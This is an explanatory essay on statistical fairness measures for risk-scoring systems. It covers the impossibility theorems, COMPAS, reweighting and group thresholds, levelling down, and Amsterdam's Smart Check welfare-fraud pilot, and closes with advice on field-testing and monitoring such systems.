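The case for equal precision is that a flag should give an investigator equally good grounds for a visit, whichever group the claimant belongs to. Precision is convenient because the office can calculate it from the claims it investigates, but it leaves out all the others. In the example, 100 of the 500 unflagged newcomers' claims contain an error (20%), against 60 of the 700 unflagged settled residents' claims (about 9%). The absence of a flag is therefore better evidence of a correct claim for settled residents than for newcomers.

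Calibration within groups applies to the score itself, before anybody sets a threshold. For every score s and each group,

P(error | score = s, group) = s

Among people who score 0.6, then, 60 per cent of newcomers and 60 per cent of settled residents have an error in their claim. Without this property, officials have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, imagines a college admissions score on which men with a 7 have a 70 per cent chance of graduating and women have a 60 per cent chance, so a committee that knew this would prefer the men.

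Calibration suits a score that several officials use for different decisions with different thresholds. However, it is a weak test for unfairness, because ordinary machine learning often achieves it without any attempt to be fair.

Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. Fleisher treats it as a separate approach and cites Dwork and colleagues (2012) for it. For any two people i and j,

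|score(i) − score(j)| ≤ d(i, j)

where d is a measure of how much the two differ in respects that matter to the decision. People who are nearly alike must get nearly the same score. This speaks to the claimant who complains that her case is just like her neighbour's, and it suits decisions where people broadly agree on what makes two cases alike, such as marking an exam. The difficulty is in defining d. If poor language skills count as a relevant difference, the system may score a newcomer and a settled resident very differently without violating the condition. Developers who choose individual fairness therefore still have to answer the question that equity raises, about which differences are relevant.

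The choice of measure also depends on what happens after a flag, because the same pattern of right and wrong flags can be objectionable in one use and harmless in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* discusses a tool that wrongly labels more Black than white prisoners as high risk. This seems unfair to Black prisoners if the label keeps people in prison, but not if it brings them useful services.

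### Why the measures conflict

Conflicts of this kind are older than machine learning. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that no test could satisfy them all at once. The current debate began in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. US courts use it to help decide on bail, sentencing and parole.

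The newsroom ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrest records. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that Black and white defendants with a high-risk label were equally likely to be rearrested, and other researchers showed that the scores were calibrated.

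Chouldechova examined data on 6,150 of these defendants and found support for both sides. The scores were roughly calibrated, and precision was equal at any cutoff of 4 or higher, but the false positive and false negative rates differed at every cutoff. She then showed why this had to happen. With p for the base rate and PPV for precision (short for positive predictive value), every table of right and wrong flags satisfies

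FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The newcomers' column shows where this comes from. Multiplying the 1,000 claims by the base rate (0.5) and the detection rate, 1 − FNR (0.8), gives 400 correct flags. At 80 per cent precision, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones, so 100 flags are wrong. Dividing those 100 by the 500 newcomers without an error gives a false positive rate of 20 per cent. For settled residents, the same steps give 240 correct flags and 60 wrong ones, but 700 people have no error, so the rate is about 8.6 per cent. The rate is lower for settled residents because, at the same precision, fewer correct flags mean fewer wrong ones, and these are divided by a larger number of people without an error.

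The office can choose which equality to give up. If it kept precision at 80 per cent and cut the newcomers' false positive rate to 8.6 per cent, it would catch only about 34 per cent of their errors, against 80 per cent for settled residents. It could instead use a system that caught 80 per cent of errors and flagged 14 per cent of correct claims in both groups. Then 85 per cent of flagged claims from newcomers would contain errors, compared with 71 per cent of those from settled residents. It could also equalise false positive rates at 20 per cent without helping any newcomers, by wrongly investigating 80 more settled residents.

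In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. With those rates, Chouldechova's identity implies that a tool with equal precision and equal detection for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed fewer of the Black defendants who reoffended. These figures don't vindicate the tool, because the identity holds for any recorded outcome, and the records show who was arrested, which depends partly on where the police look.

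Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores without a threshold. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people with the outcome have the same average score in each group, and people without the outcome also have the same average score in each group. Scores can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

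The example shows why. Let y be the average score of claims with an error and x the average score of correct claims, and suppose that both are the same for newcomers and settled residents. If the scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate:

0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5

0.3y + 0.7x = 0.3

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, so every claim with an error scores 1, every correct claim scores 0, and the system never makes a mistake. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so it would still apply if the office replaced the software with experienced officials who estimated the risks themselves.

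Matsui Smola and Smola go further, proving that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy even two of three general conditions: the same distribution of scores in each group, the same distribution in each group among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for each score in every group. They also prove that no finite list of measures can certify a system as fair. If the groups' data differ at all, some further comparison will reveal a difference, even when base rates are equal. This is a useful warning to anyone who sells fairness certificates, but the theorem counts every difference between the groups as a possible unfairness, including many that nobody has reason to object to.

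Equal base rates would not guarantee equal treatment either. Than shows that unequal performance can arise because developers have limited data, even when a perfectly fair and accurate rule exists. Small groups are harder to learn about. This result concerns worst cases, but Rotterdam came close to one when it scored young people using 52 training records.

### How much unfairness there is to distribute

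An office that cannot make everything equal will want to know how unequal things have to be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an answer for scores that are calibrated overall, meaning across the whole population but not necessarily within each group:

weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = mean squared error × gap in group prevalence

Miscalibration is the difference between groups in how often people with the same score have the outcome. Imbalance is the difference between groups in the average score of people with the same outcome. The weights are larger where there are more people and both groups are well represented. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't.

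The gap in group prevalence is a fact about the population. Newcomers make 500 of the 800 claims with errors (0.625) and 500 of the 1,200 correct claims (0.417), a gap of 0.208.

A useless score that gave every claim 0.4, the overall base rate, makes a simple check. Its mean squared error would be 0.24, and 0.24 × 0.208 is 0.05. Everyone would have the same score, so there would be no imbalance and all the unfairness would be miscalibration. Newcomers would have errors 20 percentage points more often than settled residents with the same score. The weight for two groups of equal size is 0.25, and 0.2 × 0.25 is also 0.05.

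Now suppose the office has a better score, with an error of 0.15. That leaves 0.15 × 0.208, or about 0.031, to distribute. This amount is small, but so are the weights. If the score were calibrated within both groups, the whole amount would have to be imbalance. Spread evenly over correct and incorrect claims, it would put newcomers' average scores about 13 points out of 100 above those of settled residents with the same outcome. If the office removed the imbalance instead, newcomers' claims would, on a weighted average, contain errors at least 12.5 percentage points more often than settled residents' claims with the same score.

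Halving the error to 0.075 halves the amount to about 0.016. This contradicts the common belief that fairness requires giving up accuracy. Making a score fairer on one measure may well reduce its accuracy, but that loss then increases the total. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments, which included the COMPAS data, correction methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another.

They also extend the identity to yes-or-no flags. For the flags in the original example, the total is about 0.028. Roughly 0.011 comes from the gap in false positive rates, and the other 0.017 comes from the claims the system did not flag, where newcomers have errors more often. An office that looked only at precision and detection would miss both of these differences.

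The identity's most important limit is that the sum is signed. Suppose that newcomers with correct claims scored higher than settled residents with correct claims, while newcomers with errors scored lower than settled residents with errors. These two gaps would partly cancel, although both are unfair to somebody. The total can therefore be small even when the gaps are large, and halving the error does not guarantee that any particular gap will shrink. Elzayn and Goldin present this cancelling as a mathematical fact and do not claim that it is ethically acceptable.

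The simple form also holds only for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose the office predicted the amount overpaid, which was spread evenly from €0 to €1,000, and could tell only whether it was above or below €500. It would predict €750 for claims in the upper half and €250 for those in the lower half. Suppose newcomers made 90 per cent of the claims in the upper half and 10 per cent in the lower half, and that within each half the amount was unrelated to group. The newcomers' average overpayment would be €700 and the settled residents' €300, but the predictions would be calibrated in both groups, and people with the same overpayment would always get the same prediction. Real data are unlikely to meet these conditions, but the example shows that the conflict does not apply to all predictions.

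### Ways round the conflict

One way to ease the conflict between fairness measures is to allow small violations of each. Elzayn and Goldin report a 2023 study by Bell and colleagues, who found that this often makes it feasible to satisfy several measures approximately, especially with an accurate model. Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that it does not always work, because meeting all their fairness conditions even approximately requires nearly equal base rates across groups or nearly perfect prediction.

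How near depends on how large a gap the office will tolerate. In the example, if it allowed no gap in calibration or balance above 5 percentage points, the largest total it could accept would be about 0.024. An error of 0.15 produces a total of 0.031, which is too high. The office would need to reduce the error below about 0.12, and even that might not be enough.

The office could also apply separate criteria to scores and decisions. Reich and Vijaykumar, whose work Elzayn and Goldin also describe, require the score to be calibrated and the final decision to have equal error rates. Both requirements can sometimes be met, because calibration covers every score, whereas error rates depend only on who ends up above the threshold. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, note that suitable scores exist only under certain conditions. Precision still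 differs between groups, as Chouldechova's identity requires. In the system with 80 per cent detection and 14 per cent wrong flags, for instance, an investigator who saw only the list of flags would have weaker grounds for visiting settled residents, even if the scores were perfectly calibrated.

Penn and Patty question the impossibility results' assumption that base rates stay fixed whatever the system does. People may behave differently when they know the consequences of being flagged. In Penn and Patty's method, the designer first adds some randomness to the decisions so that detection and false positive rates are the same in both groups. The designer then adjusts the stakes, such as the size of a fine or reward, separately for each group until both groups behave alike. This makes the base rates equal, which removes the conflict between fairness measures.

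The drawback is that the same decision may carry different consequences for members of different groups. Penn and Patty compare this to income-scaled penalties, and add that equal stakes are still possible in many circumstances. A more basic condition is that people must be able to change the outcome itself. A higher fine will not help a newcomer who misread a form, but a translated form might. If translation brought the newcomers' base rate down to 30 per cent, equal precision and detection would give both groups a false positive rate of 8.6 per cent. The office would have removed the conflict by reducing a burden, without changing the model.

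Another proposal, by Beigang, is to compare only people who are similar in every respect except group membership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this assumes group membership can be separated from everything that goes with it, which scholars who regard race and sex as socially constructed deny. The benefits office would have the same problem, because matching newcomers with settled residents would mean choosing newcomers who read the language equally well and leaving out the people it was worried about.

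### Whether fairness requires any of these measures

The conflict matters less if most of the measures are not requirements of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that most are not, using a thought experiment about coins. Everyone receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the number on each label as its score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Hedden considers the algorithm perfectly fair because it ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant information, and predicts as well as anyone could.

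Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 with 0.6 and 10 with 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels indicate, each room has 10 heads among 20 people, so the base rates are equal. The results still differ:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
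| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50/50. It violates ten of the eleven group measures that Hedden considers and satisfies only calibration within groups. He concludes that a measure is not a necessary condition of fairness if a perfectly fair algorithm can violate it. He allows that a violation may still be evidence of unfairness, and that a fair prediction can feed into an unfair decision. In that case, the remedy may be something other than changing the prediction, such as different thresholds or social reform.

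Hedden's logic is sound, since one counterexample is enough to refute a claim of necessity. Critics mostly object to what the example leaves out. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises one such reply, by Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues. Nobody's room affected the coin they got, whereas race and class affect both what people do and what an algorithm can find out about them. Hedden acknowledges this difference but thinks his argument does not depend on it.

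The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies that explain why it might. Grant points out that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, so a reliable borrower in a poor neighbourhood has trouble showing that she differs from her neighbours. This problem doesn't arise with the coins, because every label is accurate. Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and developers could improve it without unreasonable cost to others. On their view, unequal error rates matter because of how the inequality arose and what somebody could do about it. Neither consideration applies in room B, where the errors come from chance and nobody can reduce them.

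Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, challenges calibration, the one measure that Hedden keeps. Hu disputes its defenders' claim that a calibrated score means the same thing for members of different groups, because everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose that newcomers who score 0.6 have errors 60 per cent of the time, as calibration requires, but that the figure is 75 per cent for the self-employed among them and 45 per cent for the rest. An official has no reason to read a self-employed newcomer's score as 60 per cent rather than 75 just because the office checked calibration for newcomers. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. Calibration can still be useful, but Hu's argument removes its special status among fairness measures.

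In *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Sharad Goel says that calibration is desirable but does little to guarantee equitable decisions. He also argues that equalising error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

Fleisher draws the most workable conclusion, which is to treat every measure as possible evidence of fairness or unfairness. The strength of that evidence depends on what people know about the case. Like a smoke alarm, a measure can give false alarms and miss real problems but still be worth keeping. The gap in COMPAS's false positive rates gave people good reason to ask why the base rates differed and whether arrests were a sound measure of crime. It did not prove the tool unfair, since different base rates would produce a gap anyway.

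The office still has to specify a fairness measure in its requirement. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari argue that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have equal statistical prospects of benefit or harm. To apply this principle, the office must decide what justifies investigating one claimant and not another. If the justification is an error in the claim, newcomers and settled residents with correct claims should face the same risk of investigation, which means equalising the false positive rate. If it is the strength of the evidence available to the office, precision or calibration fits better.

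An investigation is a heavy burden on someone who has made no mistake, so the case for equal false positive rates looks stronger here. The office should then tell its investigators that flags will be right less often for settled residents. If it instead responded to each flag by phoning claimants in their own language and helping them correct the form, being overlooked would be the greater harm, and the office should switch to comparing false negative rates.

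## Correcting a scoring system and testing it in use

A benefits office has false positive rates of 20 per cent for newcomers and 8.6 per cent for settled residents. If it decides to equalise them, it can alter the training data, add a fairness constraint to the training, or leave the model unchanged and set a separate threshold for each group.

### Changing the data, the training or the threshold

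Reweighting, a method that Kamiran and Calders described in 2012, makes some training records count for more than others. The weight of each record is

P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this group and label if the two were unrelated. The denominator is the actual share.

Suppose the office trains its model on the 2,000 claims in the example. Newcomers made half of the claims, and 40 per cent of all claims contain an error. If group and error were unrelated, newcomers' claims with errors would make up 20 per cent of the sample. They make up 25 per cent, so each gets a weight of 0.2/0.25, or 0.8. Settled residents' claims with errors make up 15 per cent, so each gets a weight of 1.33. For correct claims, the weights are 1.2 for newcomers and 0.86 for settled residents. In the weighted data, 40 per cent of each group's claims contain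 an error, so using signs of being a newcomer to predict errors does less to improve the model's accuracy.

If newcomers really do make more errors, the weighted data misrepresent the population, and a score of 0.6 will tend to understate a newcomer's risk and overstate a settled resident's. If investigators instead just recorded newcomers' errors more readily, the same weights might bring the data closer to the truth. The office cannot tell which is true from the training data alone. The weights also do not guarantee any particular false positive rate, so the office has to test the new model to see what effect they had.

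A constraint acts on the training itself. The algorithm looks for the most accurate model that also satisfies a condition such as

|FPR₁ − FPR₂| ≤ ε

One way to correct a scoring system is to retrain the model repeatedly, each time raising the penalty for whatever gap remains between groups. Another, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2018, is to train a second model to predict people's group from the first model's output, and to penalise the first model whenever the prediction is correct. Both methods usually reduce accuracy. They also require control of the training, which an agency that buys its system from a vendor may not have.

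Setting a separate cutoff for each group requires only the finished scores. Suppose the office flags claims that score above 0.6. Raising the cutoff for newcomers to 0.7 might reduce their wrong flags from 100 to 43, which is 8.6 per cent of their correct claims, but it might also reduce the errors caught from 400 to 300. If a newcomer and a settled resident both scored 0.65, only the resident would be flagged, because of their group. Some software also flags people within a band of scores at random, because no fixed cutoff would make the rates match exactly, so whether these people face an investigation depends partly on chance.

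Such thresholds are the most exposed to legal challenge because the rule applied to each person openly depends on group membership. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. European law generally prohibits direct discrimination, meaning less favourable treatment on grounds such as ethnicity or sex. Reweighting and constraints are easier to defend because they normally use group membership only during training, so the office does not need to ask new claimants for it. They are not automatically lawful, however, and the office still needs sensitive data about the people in its training records.

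### How well group thresholds work

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested group thresholds in eight evaluations, in areas including criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education. Two evaluations used the same law school data, so there were seven independent sources. The main outcome was the gap in flag rates between the most and least favoured groups. The correction reduced this gap in nine of the 14 combinations of model and data set where it started above 20 percentage points, but widened it in three of the four where it started below 5 points.

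The failures at the high end were mostly problems of measurement. The test records for COMPAS, the reoffending tool, included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and groups this small determined the size of the gap. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 records, the correction succeeded in 13 of the 14 cases. The remaining failure involved a model that had almost memorised its training records, so thresholds chosen on those records did not suit new ones. The correction had originally widened this model's gap from 23.5 points to 36.3, but with thresholds chosen on separate records, it reduced the gap from 23.5 points to less than 1.

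There is weaker evidence that correction harms systems that are already nearly fair. Of the three gaps that widened, one grew from 1.8 to 1.9 points, and the other two came from a single data set that compared types of business. Still, an office with a gap of 1 point has little to gain from a correction.

The loss of accuracy varied widely. On the law school data, three models closed nearly all of the gap, but one lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy and another only 1.

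The consumer lending results show that a model can score well on a fairness ratio and still produce a bad outcome. Before correction, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, close to equality. But the share of borrowers predicted to default had risen from less than 4 per cent overall to about 40 per cent in every income group, when only 20 per cent of borrowers actually defaulted. Part of this increase came from a change in the measure of accuracy the software maximised, and Narla did not run the comparison that would separate this from the effect of the fairness correction.

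### Levelling down

In the lending case, the gap closed while the model became harsher on everyone. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that common fairness methods often produce equality by making at least one group worse off without helping another, which philosophers call levelling down.

They give the example of a system that predicts lung cancer. Suppose it identifies 80 per cent of future cases among white patients and 60 per cent among Black patients. Its developers reclassify borderline Black patients as high risk, which raises the detection rate to 70 per cent but also causes more false alarms. Going further would produce more false alarms than the hospital can accept. The developers can still close the gap by reclassifying some white patients as low risk until their detection rate also falls to 70 per cent. More white patients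 would then have undetected cancers, and no Black patient would be better off.

Software can produce this result because a requirement of equal rates does not specify how high the rates should be. Detecting no cancer in either group would satisfy it. Developers therefore usually pick the most accurate of the models whose rates are equal enough. Equalising the rates loses the least accuracy when it changes the decisions based on the model's least certain predictions, and both groups contain such cases. The disadvantaged group's rate rises and the other group's falls until they meet somewhere in between.

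Mittelstadt and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran tutorial examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, one with a training constraint and the other with reweighting. They concede that the results do not prove levelling down, because the losses may have been necessary for the gains. This is hard to check from standard fairness reports, which give only the gap between two groups and not each group's own rate. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a study of image recognition by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most methods improved equality by lowering the average detection rate for every group.

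The objection has less force when something is scarce. The hospital network had 1,200 places in its care programme, so a place not given to a white patient can go to a Black patient. One group then gains through the other's loss, which Mittelstadt and colleagues do not count as levelling down. At the benefits office, by contrast, wrongly investigating 80 more settled residents just to match the newcomers' rate would help no newcomer.

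A strict egalitarian, who values equality for its own sake, could reply that the result is still better in one respect. But most egalitarians also care about how well people's lives go, so they can agree and still reject the result overall. Parfit's view, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, provides no reason to level down, because the worse off get no benefit.

Another reply is that equality has good effects. If newcomers face far more investigations than anyone else, neighbours may come to see them as cheats, and spreading investigations more evenly might reduce that stigma. This could in principle justify some levelling down. However, the harm to the 80 people is certain, while any reduction in stigma is a guess unless somebody measures it. Mittelstadt and colleagues find that developers do not do the kind of analysis this would require.

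They propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equality. A hospital might require the system to detect at least 70 per cent of cancers in each group. For a burden such as an investigation, the standard would be a maximum. If the office allowed no group a false positive rate above 10 per cent, settled residents would already be within the limit and only the newcomers' rate would have to fall. The office would miss more errors, and a small gap could remain, but it would not wrongly investigate anyone just to make the rates equal.

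### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam applied reweighting to a real system and then tested it on live welfare applications. Normally a caseworker reads each application and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better than its caseworkers. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

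The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so that staff could see what raised or lowered a score. The 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. The system flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the decision.

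Amsterdam measured fairness by the false positive share, which is the share of a whole group that is wrongly flagged. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city chose this measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It decided against comparing the share of flags that were wrong because it thought this focused on efficiency and not on the effect on vulnerable groups.

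The false positive share is an imperfect measure of this burden because it can be equal for two groups even when people with correct claims are more likely to be wrongly flagged in one of them. If the benefits office wrongly flagged 60 of 1,000 newcomers and 60 of 1,000 settled residents, the share would be 6 per cent for both groups. But only 500 of the newcomers made correct claims, compared with 700 of the settled residents, so a newcomer with a correct claim would have a 12 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, while a settled resident with a correct claim would have an 8.6 per cent chance.

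Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the city's first model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the four measures, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were labelled "investigation-worthy", against about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants. Because these rates differed, some conflict between the measures was unavoidable.

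In 2022 the city tested this model on about a year's worth of earlier applications. Staff reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before they introduce such a system. It found the opposite bias, as caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

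The team then reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality. Among investigation-worthy cases, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the reverse among the other cases. The gap in false positive share between the two groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap in how often flags were wrong grew. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants also grew, and the city had not checked for bias against parents.

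Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that treating migrants equally overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes. The city could calculate separate weights for such combinations, but it would soon have too little data for each one. Dividing 3,400 records by sex, nationality, parenthood, two age groups and ten districts would produce 160 groups with an average of 21 records each.

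### The Participation Council's objection

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council was an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. City staff first presented Smart Check to it in late 2021, and Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had distrusted the system from the start.

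In March 2022 the council formally advised the city to stop. It argued that treating characteristics such as year of birth as risk factors was discriminatory, and that there was too little transparency and democratic control. It also said that processing so much personal data was disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Reweighting the model could not have answered this last objection, because it does not depend on how the model treats different groups.

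The city removed age and some other inputs but continued with the project. openresearch.amsterdam, which presents the city's own account, describes this as participation that played a crucial role in development. The council had asked for something else and had stopped engaging with the project after six months. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the whole council would never have supported Smart Check because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. They had reason to fear one, because the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud in the national childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm had helped select families for scrutiny.

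### The live pilot

The pilot ran between spring and late summer 2023, though published accounts differ on the dates. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The bias reversed. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The city, however, reports on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

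The published accounts do not settle this disagreement, partly because they differ on what happened during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old process, so the city had no current results from caseworkers for comparison. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any claim that the model did better or worse than caseworkers relies on earlier figures, from a time when the applicants may have been different.

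In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because he could not be certain that the system did not discriminate. De Zwart had recommended this earlier in the month. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model.

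### Why the bias reversed

Nobody has established the cause, and there may have been several. The labels are an obvious candidate, because the city admitted that deciding whether an application was "investigation-worthy" involved subjective judgement. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of a group in the past, the model could have reproduced that bias. But this does not explain why the bias changed direction between the tests and the pilot, unless the staff who judged the pilot cases applied different standards from the staff who judged the earlier ones.

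The training sample could explain a reversal more easily. It consisted of people the city had already chosen to investigate, and more than half of them were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent. Suppose that migrants in this sample often had complicated finances, and that these accounted for their higher rate of errors. Reweighting would offset this by making the model give lower scores to characteristics common among migrants. If migrants who applied in 2023 had finances no more complicated than anyone else's, the model would still lower those scores, and would therefore flag Dutch applicants more often. This is plausible, but the published results do not show whether it happened.

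The threshold was probably too low, which would explain the extra investigations. In a sample where half the cases deserve investigation, a score of 0.56 means a probability of 56 per cent. If the true share among applicants was 7 per cent and nothing else differed, the same score would mean a probability of only about 9 per cent. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix by raising the threshold, but does not think the threshold explains why the bias changed direction.

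Chance deserves more attention than it gets in the published accounts. Suppose that 800 men and 800 women applied, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. If the rate for women was 22 per cent higher, it wrongly flagged about 98 of them. Even if the model treated the sexes identically, about 15 per cent of pilots this size would produce a gap at least that large. If the model wrongly flagged 160 of the men instead, the figure would be about 4 per cent. The reversal for women could therefore be real or due to chance, which fits the city's judgement that the analysis was inconclusive.

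Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains a further weakness in the figures: when the city reran its own analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results, and the differences were too large to be rounding errors. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals. This let outsiders examine real decisions without seeing anyone's file.

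### Whether reducing one bias always increases another

The impossibility theorems show that when groups have different base rates, certain gaps between them cannot all be zero at once, but they don't rule out reducing several of those gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it compares correcting bias to whack-a-mole and says that, with different base rates, reducing bias on one definition is mathematically guaranteed to increase it on another.

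The benefits office is a counterexample. Suppose it replaces its system with a more accurate one that catches 90 per cent of errors in each group and is right about 90 per cent of the cases it flags.

| Gap between newcomers and settled residents | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 20 points | 20 points |
| False positive rate | 11.4 points | 5.7 points |
| False negative rate | 0 | 0 |
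| Share of flags that are wrong | 0 | 0 |
| False positive share | 4 points | 2 points |

The base rates are still 50 and 30 per cent, yet two gaps have halved and none has grown. The claim is closer to true when accuracy stays the same, because the accounting identity then fixes the total of miscalibration and imbalance. Reweighting does not make the inputs more informative, so Amsterdam had good reason to expect a trade-off. Even so, flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants would have reduced three of the four gaps in the first model and widened only the gap in how often flags were wrong.

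The investigators also found that helping migrants made things worse for parents. This trade-off is not mathematically inevitable. An agency that expects such a trade-off can include parents in its tests from the beginning.

### What a field test should record

An agency first needs to know how its existing process performs, because if it stops using a biased system, biased officials may make the decisions instead. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, made this point about Amsterdam's choice to stop using it. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but postponed it several times.

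In *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam concedes that it cannot fully prevent bias, because everybody has some. It describes a plan to carry out random checks as well as those prompted by suspicion. Random checks show how often people in each group make errors, whether or not anyone suspected them, so the city can see which groups its staff suspect too readily. A field test of a scoring system also needs random checks, to count the errors the system missed. The people doing the checks should not know the score, because it may influence their judgement.

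For each group, the agency should record how many people it flagged, how many of those flags were wrong and how many errors it missed. Reporting each group's rates, and not only the gaps between groups, would show whether a gap had narrowed only because the better-off group fared worse. The agency should also record what happened to people after a flag, such as home visits and delayed payments, since these are the burdens it is trying to distribute fairly.

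The test must also be large enough. If the true rates of wrongful flags were 10 per cent for men and 12.2 per cent for women, the city would need about 3,200 applicants of each sex to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. That is four times as many people as the pilot included, so De Koning's request for another 12 months was reasonable on statistical grounds. But the city could have collected the data without exposing applicants to more investigations, by running the model in the background while caseworkers continued to make the decisions, and checking a random sample of the results.

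Passing the test once is not enough, because applicants, rules and models change. Narla suggests monitoring the gap with a running total called a CUSUM. With the settings in that study, the monitor adds any excess over 11 percentage points in each period and raises an alert when the total passes 10. A gap of 15 points every month would add 4 points a month and trigger an alert in the third month. A single month at 20 points would add only 9 points and not trigger one. So far this monitor has been tested only on simulated changes. It also raised an immediate alert for nine of the 21 corrected models, because the correction had never brought their gaps below 10 points.

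Monitoring should cover staff decisions as well as scores. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examines five years of decisions at a public employment service for disparities at each stage of recruitment. It notes that independent evaluations of deployed public systems are still comparatively rare.

### When to stop

The agency should decide before launch which results would end the test. Smart Check was meant to reduce needless investigations. If it increased them, as Lighthouse Reports found, that alone justified withdrawing that version, whether or not it was biased. A gap that clearly exceeds the agreed limit is another reason to stop.

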